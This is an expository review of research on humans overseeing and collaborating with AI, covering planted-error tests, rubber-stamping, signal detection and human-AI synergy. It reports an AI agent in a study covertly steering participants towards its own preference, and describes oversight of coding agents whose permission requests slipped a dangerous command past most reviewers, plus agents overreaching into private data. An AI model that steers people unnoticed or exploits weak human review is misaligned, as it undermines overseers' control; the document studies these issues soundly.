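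When Lisa, the AI agent, was at the table or at the edge, the pairs challenged it together, pointed out its biases and looked after each other. Participants sometimes softened a position because Lisa had taken the same side and their partner might feel outnumbered. Out of politeness, people also let Lisa speak during lulls or asked for its opinion when they already agreed. Most pairs who invited it in from the edge let it stay for the rest of the discussion.

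In the private rooms, people rarely argued with Lisa. They asked specific questions and tended to accept answers that seemed to support their own ideas, even when Lisa had worked its own preference into those answers. One pair had agreed to build a school course around cultural experiences, but after visiting their private rooms they came back talking about trade. Some people also used Lisa against their partners, including one who asked for "the best argument that'll just destroy their reasoning".

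The participants' own ratings of Lisa's influence on the final decision did not differ significantly between the layouts. Johnson and colleagues base the claim of unnoticed influence on their reading of the conversations. Lisa had the same preference in every run of a given task, so they can't measure its influence by comparing pairs who heard opposite recommendations. The finding is plausible but unquantified. It is a reason for the transport department to let analysts question the agents in the shared workspace, where a colleague can see the answers, as well as in separate chats.

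### Questions that go to the agents

Even in a shared discussion, people may find agents easier to talk to than colleagues. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) arranged 15 discussions about the ethics of new technology, each with three students, three AI participants and an AI moderator. The students addressed 59 of their 74 questions (79.7%) to agents. If they had chosen at random among the three agents and two other students, the share would have been 60%. They asked one another only 15 questions, an average of one per discussion.

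The students preferred to ask the agents because they worried that a question to another student might sound confrontational, and an agent had no feelings to hurt. The quality of the answers was not the reason, as they rated their fellow students higher on contribution, diversity of views and influence, and complained that the agents agreed with almost everything. One student admitted that asking the agent instead produced only about 80% of the desired answer.

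The ratings may understate the agents' influence. One student kept wondering whether an agent that often brought up marginalised people would be satisfied with a proposed solution. The agents also prompted some contributions from students. When a student listed a "data manager" among the people a product would affect, an agent asked what that meant, which another student had thought too obvious to ask. The first student then came up with a specific worry about the misuse of private data.

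Seo and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't say how much the students would have talked to one another without agents. They explain that a fair comparison is difficult because removing the agents would halve the group, and replacing them with people would change the mix of personalities and viewpoints. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) compared human-AI teams with all-human teams in a virtual-reality task that required coordinated movement. The people communicated less and were less engaged when one teammate was an AI, and their teams performed worse. Steering together differs from weighing evidence, but the result suggests that the loss of human communication isn't limited to polite students.

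### Less effort or different work

Talking less might be a sign of *social loafing*, in which people put less effort into a task because others share it. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* found that people who generally tend to loaf also reported less effort when they worked with a virtual assistant. This doesn't show whether the assistant caused them to put in less effort. A better test compares people who do a task alone with people who do the same task with a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) did this in *Lean back or lean in?* with workers inspecting circuit boards, some of whom received boards that a robot had already checked.

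In Johnson and colleagues' discussions, participants with strong preferences reported less loafing when Lisa was at the table than in the other layouts. The evidence for this difference is borderline, because the paper prints a p-value of 0.046 but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.056. These participants also said they looked for errors more when Lisa was at the edge of the screen than when they consulted it privately. Participants with flexible preferences showed neither difference.

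A drop in visible activity can also mean that people have changed what they do. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people who made advertisements with an AI partner did about 62% less direct editing of the text than people with a human partner. However, they submitted 50% more advertisements per person and edited images more often. They had delegated the writing, so they had less influence on the wording, but counting only text edits would understate their work.

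People don't necessarily feel less responsible when they work with an AI. In a scenario about discrimination in bank lending, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) asked 302 people to rate their own responsibility from 0 to 100. The average rating was 47.8 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. This result doesn't fit the simplest explanation of loafing, that people feel less responsible because an AI shares the work. It also doesn't show whether people who feel more responsible check more carefully.

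### Discussing before or after the AI answers

A group can choose when to bring in the AI. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot that answered 13 correctly, including the first nine. All the students first answered alone. Some groups of four then discussed the puzzle for a minute, agreed on an answer, saw the chatbot's answer and took another minute to decide. Other groups saw the chatbot's answer before discussing the puzzle for two minutes.

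Groups that talked first relied less on the chatbot. They were less likely to give up a correct answer for the chatbot's wrong one, but more likely to keep a wrong answer when the chatbot was right. Natali and colleagues suspect that early agreement leads to groupthink, and a minute may also be too short to reconsider it. The groups that talked first got 75% of the puzzles right, compared with 79% for those that saw the chatbot's answer first, a difference of less than one puzzle per group. The paper describes six groups, although its statistics imply seven, and either number is too small to show which order is better.

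Another advantage of talking first is that it leaves a record of what the group would have decided without the AI. When the AI speaks first, the effects of the discussion and the AI can't be separated. In the groups that talked first, combining the members' individual answers gave 50% accuracy, discussion raised it to 58%, and the chatbot raised it to 75%. The paper's abstract calls discussion with peers the most powerful booster of human performance, but here the chatbot added about twice as much.

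### Games, strangers and five-minute discussions

Most of these discussions were very short. The charity groups talked for five minutes, and Chen and colleagues recommended a minute per sentence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares people who deliberate with each other to one person who deliberates with two language models, which the ethics study did not do. But it limited each person in the human discussions to three turns of 50 words. An analyst who has three months for the bus line can gather evidence that no agent has, but she also has time to get used to the agents' way of framing the problem. Short experiments can't show which of these effects is stronger.

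The people in the charity and ethics discussions were strangers, while Johnson and colleagues' pairs knew each other, which may be why they were so quick to defend one another against Lisa. Colleagues who have worked together for years might resist agents better than strangers do, or be even more reluctant to question each other openly. None of the participants would have to answer for the decision a year later, and hardly any had the right to reject what the group produced. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how people would behave if they had a veto, a professional reputation and an angry neighbourhood to face.

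The tangram game also can't show whether agents would yield to a good argument from a human, because its players could only offer a description, not explain why it was better. A hidden-profile task could test this directly if the agents were full members of the group instead of facilitators. The experimenter would give one person a decisive fact that no agent has, such as the date of the school holiday, and record whether it reaches the shared workspace, whether the agents use it, and whether it changes the decision.

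## Tests that plant errors for the person to catch

Someone who rubber-stamps proposals approves sound and unsound ones alike, so the most direct way to detect this is to submit a proposal with a known flaw. The farming-cooperative trial couldn't do this because both options in each decision were defensible. If the transport department doubles the passenger count in one bus-line draft and the analyst signs it, the department learns that the analyst missed the error. Ordinary approvals can't show this because those drafts may have been sound.

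### Weapons that aren't in the bag

Airports have tested their security staff this way for years. Software takes a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb and projects it onto the scan of a real passenger's bag. Many countries require the practice (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports in the EU, screeners who catch too few of the planted images must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the planted images.

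That figure is informative only if the planted weapons look real. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged 34% to contain a visual artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with bags. A screener who learns to spot guns that float at odd angles will score well without getting better at finding real ones. A department that plants errors in an AI's drafts has the same problem, because the errors a colleague invents may look quite different from those the AI makes.

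### Two ways to miss the same errors

A reviewer's *hit rate* is the share of planted errors she catches. To interpret it, we also need her *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound proposals she wrongly rejects. Suppose Carla and Dina both catch 30% of planted errors, but Carla also rejects 25% of sound proposals and Dina only 1%. Carla can barely tell good proposals from bad ones, while Dina can do so fairly well but approves anything that doesn't look terrible.

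Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each proposal gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is, that unsound proposals look more suspicious on average, and that she objects when the impression passes a threshold. Her *sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of the two kinds of proposal, and c is the position of her threshold:

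d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means she can't distinguish sound from unsound proposals. A positive c means she leans towards approval.

| | Carla | Dina |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 30% | 30% |
| Sound proposals rejected | 25% | 1% |
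| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.15 | 1.80 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.60 | 1.43 |

To catch 70% of the errors, Dina would have to reject about 10% of the sound proposals, while Carla would have to reject 65%. Encouraging Dina to object more often would therefore help a lot, but Carla needs training or better evidence.

Measuring only accuracy can also hide a difference in thresholds between two kinds of AI assistance, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out. In that study, expertise did not protect people from the threshold shift that the AI system's design could cause.

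Small tests need a correction, because a reviewer who catches none or all of the planted errors would get an infinite d′. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding one half to the number of catches and one to the number of planted errors. A reviewer who misses all seven then gets a hit rate of 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 6%.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent planted-error test of people supervising an AI agent. Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running many commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

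Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

The check also blocked all but six of the commands that the testers refused, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had refused the 116 commands that the check allowed at the same rate as those it blocked, they would have refused about 16. On this evidence, human review added almost nothing to the automated check.

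The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed a file. People probably read more carefully when their own work is at risk, although knowing they were being evaluated should also have made the testers more careful. Anthropic was justifying a change that made the automated check the default, and a low human score supported its case. It doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If it didn't, testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how fast they clicked.

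The testers' false-alarm rate is missing. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, roughly how often ordinary users refuse a permission request, their d′ was about 0.8. If they refused one in a thousand, it was about 2.0, and their main problem was a habit of approving requests. Neither value of d′ means much if most testers never read the command. Since each tester saw only one planted command, the 13.6% could mean that one tester in seven reads everything or that every tester reads one request in seven. An employer would choose different people in the first case and change the job in the second.

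People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one condition, 34 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that ran errands and planned a trip. They approved or refused each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8, the same as Dina's. They might have scored higher if the planted errors had been clearer. Most of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach but many people would welcome.

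Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants only had to judge permission requests, each request described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were wrong. Anthropic's testers were trying to write code, and the permission requests interrupted them.

### Confident reviewers

Reading the AI's work doesn't guarantee that a person will catch its errors either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

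When programmers missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so a department will learn little by asking its reviewers whether they are sure. Time was a better indicator. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair itself. Those who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing, so careful checking may look like inactivity in a computer log.

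In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a log of an agent's actions missed small but important errors. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Experts have more knowledge to check an AI's suggestion against, but they can still follow a wrong one. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

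In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers used an AI assistant to examine default judgments, which are court rulings against people who never respond to a lawsuit. The reviewers caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some. They checked one legal requirement at a time, which may have helped because a narrow question is harder to approve without thinking than a whole case.

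People may also trust a machine less than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed each first reading, which came from either a person or an AI. After a wrong first reading, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the error.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers accept wrong answers because they see them too early, having them judge before they see the AI's answer should help. A randomised study in *npj Digital Medicine* from November 2026 tested this with 48 physicians who classified heart sounds. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%, and that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered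 that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked.

The AI was always wrong in the last block, so the physicians could reach 58% accuracy only by overruling it. That catch rate is far higher than the testers' 13.6%, but if there were only two categories to choose from, guessing alone would have given 50%.

One group of physicians formed a view before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the last block they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Neely gives no margin of error for this difference, and the groups were small, since the study had only 48 participants. Over a third of them were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly. The result is good evidence that judging first does not reliably help, though only weak evidence that it does harm.

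An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to judge first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the advice. On meals where the AI was wrong, the results were:

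| | Followed the AI's error | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Judge first, wait or click | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | — | 49% |

The three delaying designs reduced overreliance. But across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient about equally often with and without the delay (57% and 56%), so rejecting good advice must have cancelled out most of their gains on the AI's errors. The students who discussed logic puzzles before seeing a chatbot's answer showed a similar pattern. The experiment's main comparison also pooled the three designs, so the improvement can't be attributed to judging first in particular.

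This still leaves a conflict, because the last heart-sound block contained no good advice to reject. The most likely explanation is that judging first makes people use what they know, which helps only if they know enough. The online workers could see the food, and without AI they found the right ingredient in 49% of the difficult meals, so those who scored 8% with AI had mostly stopped looking. In the last heart-sound block, the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw, so the physicians' first opinions rested on confusing evidence and may not have been worth defending.

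Answering first can even make matters worse. If the physicians chose between two categories, anyone whose first answer was wrong then saw the AI give the same answer, which must have looked like confirmation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their own estimate before seeing an AI's, but leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or reinforces a wrong first answer. An experiment could settle this by varying both the order of the two estimates and the quality of the person's own evidence.

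### Sceptics and enthusiasts

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of spelling errors and invented numbers, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. Those rules were on the screen, so the difficulty was in applying them.

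A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also "corrected" more figures that were right. In signal-detection terms, they had a lower threshold for objecting, and it's unclear whether they were better at telling right figures from wrong ones. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, so anyone who objected more often had an advantage. In an office where 3% of proposals are unsound, the sceptics might well be less accurate than the enthusiasts, though still more useful if a missed error does serious harm.

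Beck and colleagues also found that workers flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure for each one. They made fewer needless corrections too, so accuracy barely changed. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference.

### Why rare errors get through

Errors made up more than half of the scored figures in the greenhouse-gas task and more than a third of the actions in Yan's task. Errors are usually much rarer in real work, and people miss rare things more often. In an artificial baggage-screening task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, cutting the share of bags with a weapon from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

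Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets became rare, people needed stronger evidence before reporting one, with thresholds rising by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals showed no reliably smaller shift than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that the true effect is somewhat smaller than this estimate.

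Some of this is rational. The best threshold requires the evidence to favour an error by a factor of at least

(share of sound proposals ÷ share of unsound ones) × (cost of a needless objection ÷ cost of a missed error)

before the reviewer objects. Suppose that a missed error costs ten times as much as a needless objection. With her sensitivity of 1.8, Dina should then behave as follows:

| Unsound proposals | Errors she should catch | Sound proposals she should reject |
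|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 65% |
| 3% | 60% | 6% |
| 0.3% | 15% | 0.2% |

Dina would look almost infallible in a test where half the proposals are bad. If the agents improve until only three proposals in a thousand are unsound, she can be expected to miss most of those, even if she is no lazier or less skilled than before. A low catch rate therefore does not always mean that the reviewer was negligent. It is harder to excuse when the error is as obvious as a clearly dangerous command, because a reviewer who reads the command should recognise the danger at once.

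Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures, because it makes errors more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the rare real Ts when the researchers added extra trials with a T and pointed it out afterwards. When the targets were T and O, detection improved mainly for whichever letter appeared more often in the extra trials. An analyst who keeps finding planted errors in passenger counts will probably get better at checking those counts, but she may not notice that the agents' survey left out half the housing estate.

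Any extra alertness may also fade quickly. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a single planted error won't keep people careful for a whole year.

The transport department must choose between measuring the analyst's ordinary behaviour and improving it. Planting a few well-hidden errors disturbs her habits least but gives only a rough estimate of her catch rate. If she catches 8 of 12, the true rate could be between about 40% and 86%. Planting errors often and giving immediate feedback produces a better estimate and probably improves her checking, but it measures how she checks when she expects to be tested. Airports run their tests this way, which may partly explain their screeners' 88% catch rate.

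### What a catch rate leaves out

Neely proposes that executives who rely on human oversight should plant known errors and show that their reviewers catch them. Neely says that executives who can't show this have no human in the loop. This is a sensible standard for people whose job is to catch errors, but it's too narrow a test of whether someone took part in the reasoning.

Suppose the analyst misses every false number that the department plants in the bus-line drafts. But at the start, she told the agents that the line must serve the hospital's night staff, and she suggested an on-demand minibus, which they hadn't considered. The city adopts the minibus. She is a poor checker, but the decision would have been quite different without her. Her colleague catches every false number but never questions the goal or the options, so he makes the agents' plan more reliable without otherwise shaping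 it.

Catching an error also has to affect the group's decision. If the agents ignore the analyst's objection, her hit rate goes up but the city still builds the wrong line. A planted-error test should therefore record both whether the reviewer objects and what the group does with the objection.

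## Comparisons of results with and without the person

A planted-error test shows whether the analyst notices mistakes, but not whether the city gets better bus lines because she is in the group. Finding that out requires comparing the group's results with what the agents achieve without her. A full comparison tests the person alone, the AI alone and both together on the same problems.

Suppose the department takes 100 old proposals whose outcomes it knows. The analyst alone judges 70 of them correctly, the agents alone 80, and the mixed group 76. Researchers call the group's 6-point improvement over the person alone *augmentation*. They call the result *synergy* only if the group also beats the agents alone. Here it doesn't, and the analyst's added value is −4 points, the difference between the group's score and the agents' score.

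If a mixed group does worse than its AI would alone, the person is influencing its decisions, not just rubber-stamping them. Had the analyst signed whatever the agents proposed, the group would have scored 80. It scored 76, so her presence changed at least four decisions, and more if some of the changes were improvements.

### The average of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro et al. converted each difference into Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points.

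On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly unfair to the mixed groups because its baseline is whichever of the two scored higher in the same experiment, and when their scores are close, which one is higher depends partly on chance.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person cost 0.54 relative to the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface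 and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones overruled the AI often enough to score four points lower than they would have by rubber-stamping its answers.

The kind of task mattered too. The combination did worse than the better of the two when people had to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27), but better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't (p = 0.006). In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, whereas someone who makes an image with an AI can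 supply the idea and leave the routine details to the machine. The bus-line group does both kinds of work, so the analyst may add more when the group drafts options than when she chooses among them.

### Newer AI and the missing comparison

Most of those experiments used older systems that classify or predict. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. Their analysis covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

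The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, about 9% of the total, because the other experiments didn't test the AI alone. Most of this research can therefore show that AI helps people, but not whether people improve the AI's results. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, and excluding the outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it must be well behind those of late 2026.

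Groups that divided the work between the person and the AI came closer to synergy than groups that didn't (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments because they tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests.

Participants may also do badly because they never find out when the AI is wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 problems, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback in any condition. Where the AI explained its answers, combinations with feedback beat the better member by 0.30, while those without it fell short by 0.31. The gain with feedback is uncertain, and none of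 the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies might explain the difference. The result is still discouraging for the analyst, because nobody can tell her whether a bus line was a good idea until it has run for some time.

### One-way advice and conversation

When an AI gives a finished recommendation, a person can do little except accept or reject it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, examined what happens when people can talk to the AI instead. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone, then others with a randomly assigned language model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

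Someone who happens to get easy questions will look skilled, so Riedl and Weidmann estimated people's ability and the questions' difficulty together:

P(correct answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a person whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Each person has one ability for working alone and another for working with AI, and each question has a separate difficulty for each of these conditions.

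People alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 points, and working with Llama raised it by about 16. Riedl and Weidmann call these increases synergy, though they are augmentation by the definitions of Vaccaro and colleagues. The pairs also achieved synergy in the stricter sense, since they beat the better of their two members.

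The clearest sign of human influence is that the gap between the two models shrank from 32 points when they worked alone to about 6 when they worked with people. If people had simply copied the AI's answers, the gap would have stayed at 32.

Another test looks at people who gave a provisional answer before consulting the AI. In 1,395 cases, exactly one of the two answers, the person's or the AI's, was right. Riedl and Weidmann took the rate at which people kept their own answer when it was right and added the rate at which they switched to the AI's answer when that was right. Always keeping one's own answer gives 100% + 0%, and always switching gives 0% + 100%, so people who choose without regard to which answer is right total 100% on average. The actual total was 147%, so people had some ability to recognize the right answer.

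They also improved on questions that the AI alone usually got wrong. Riedl and Weidmann take this as evidence that the conversation produced something neither side had. The result is suggestive, but the cut-off for these questions was 50% accuracy in a separate test. A model that fails a question in that test may still answer it correctly in a conversation, or supply a useful step.

People's ability alone and their ability with AI were only moderately related, with a correlation of 0.34 overall and 0.64 among those who had answered six questions alone, which gives a more precise estimate. Even allowing for the uncertainty in the higher figure, at least 38% of the variation in people's ability with AI is unrelated to how well they work alone. People whose messages took account of what the AI knew and needed to know did better with it, but not reliably better without it. A language model rated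 the messages, and Riedl and Weidmann can't rule out that some other trait explains both the messages and the results. Still, a department that picks its best solo analyst for a mixed group may not be picking the best member.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied their approach to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which 1,621 people classified reviews or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some worked alone. The others saw an AI's answer and its confidence, often with an explanation, but could not reply to the AI.

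| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| Logic questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

The person and the AI together beat either one alone on all three tasks, but only because the AI was usually right. On each of the 23 items that the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people who worked alone. Advice of this kind pulls people towards one answer, whether or not it is right. People can't ask the AI to check a step, or tell it something it has overlooked. If people reacted to the advice in the same way however often it was wrong, the benefit for book reviews would disappear once the AI got about 37% of them wrong.

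This doesn't prove that conversation caused the difference. The two datasets involved different people, tasks and AI systems, and nobody assigned participants at random to one-way advice or a conversation. Both language models also date from 2024, and stronger models leave a person much less to correct.

### A shared workspace without real people

In a shared workspace, a useful remark also has to make it into the final document. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how such contributions get lost. They simulated all the human collaborators, using the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2, that played the AI agent.

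In each of 38 archaeology tasks, the teams had to analyse data files and write a hypothesis. The AI agent alone scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a simulated data specialist lowered the score to 0.69, adding a simulated researcher to 0.68, and adding both to 0.63.

The researchers then had the team members record, before starting, who knew what and what evidence the answer would need. The members also decided which actions required approval, and from whom. The teams with one simulated colleague now scored 0.72 and 0.73, and the team with two scored 0.76. The team with two scored 0.69 with only the shared record and 0.64 with only the approvals.

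One task asked in which century copper had its first peak. In the unstructured team, the simulated data specialist asked for broader evidence, but the agent carried on with its own method and recorded the 9th century BCE instead of the correct 35th. The specialist was a bystander, like the analyst whose remark about the school holiday goes unused. The structured team checked its method before calculating and revised its analysis.

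With standard errors of about 0.05, the structured team's lead over the lone agent (0.76 against 0.71) could easily be chance. Its lead over the unstructured team is more convincing. Since every member ran on the same model, the simulated colleagues had different instructions but no knowledge that the agent lacked. A real analyst could add more because she knows the city, or less because her other work leaves little time to answer three times as many messages. The experiment is useful for designing workspaces, but it doesn't measure how much real people contribute in them.

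Experiments with real people in a shared workspace often have no condition in which the AI works without the person. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025), 1,258 people each made advertisements with an AI agent that could see and edit the same draft, though only the person could submit it. The researchers varied the agent's personality through its prompt, and some pairings produced noticeably worse work. Extraverted people paired with a "conscientious" agent, for example, made advertisements that raters scored 0.39 standard deviations lower. In the worst pairings, the agent pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more, which suggests that a person can have too much influence over an agent. But no agent worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether the people improved the advertisements.

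### Judging separately

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides.

They compared the tree with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets, which contained more than 41,000 decisions on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. They reconstructed the tree's results by pairing the answers of people who had worked without AI, rather than running it live. The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

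The advantage comes from errors that don't coincide. If two people are each right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

h² + 2h(1 − h)a

If two people who are each right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time answer independently and the majority answer is used, the result is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than any of the three alone. A wrong answer from the AI is adopted only if at least one of the two people independently makes the same mistake. When the AI advises people instead, its mistake can mislead someone who would otherwise have been right.

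In the data, though, the main problem with advice was that people ignored it when it was right. When the AI correctly disagreed with them, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while the second person in the tree sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The tree was therefore about 12 points less accurate than advice on cases the AI got wrong and about 10 points more accurate on cases it got right. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The 47% also shows that errors were not fully independent, since people and the AI tended to get the same cases wrong.

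The comparison favours the tree in one respect, because the tree adds a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas the advised person works without a colleague. Some of the improvement may come from the extra person rather than the independence. A fairer test would also give the advised person a colleague to settle disagreements.

The procedure is an unusually strong safeguard against rubber-stamping because no answer from the AI takes effect unless at least one person has reached the same answer without seeing the AI's. Someone who clicks at random will still agree with the AI half the time, but she can't copy its answer. However, the people and the AI never exchange ideas, so the analyst couldn't tell the agents about the school holiday, and they couldn't show her a cost she had missed. The tree also needs a question with two possible answers, so the department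 could use it to approve a finished plan but not to draft one.

Varied errors can come from people who use the AI as well as from people kept away from it. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who diagnosed cancer with an AI's help made fewer mistakes than people without it, and their remaining mistakes were more varied. Combining several people's diagnoses by majority vote also improved accuracy more in the group that had help. People without AI may share errors too, and good advice can remove some of those.

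### Physicians and five language models

A diagnosis can have thousands of possible answers, which makes independent judgments harder to combine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform for medical professionals, along with 40,762 responses from physicians. They gave the cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

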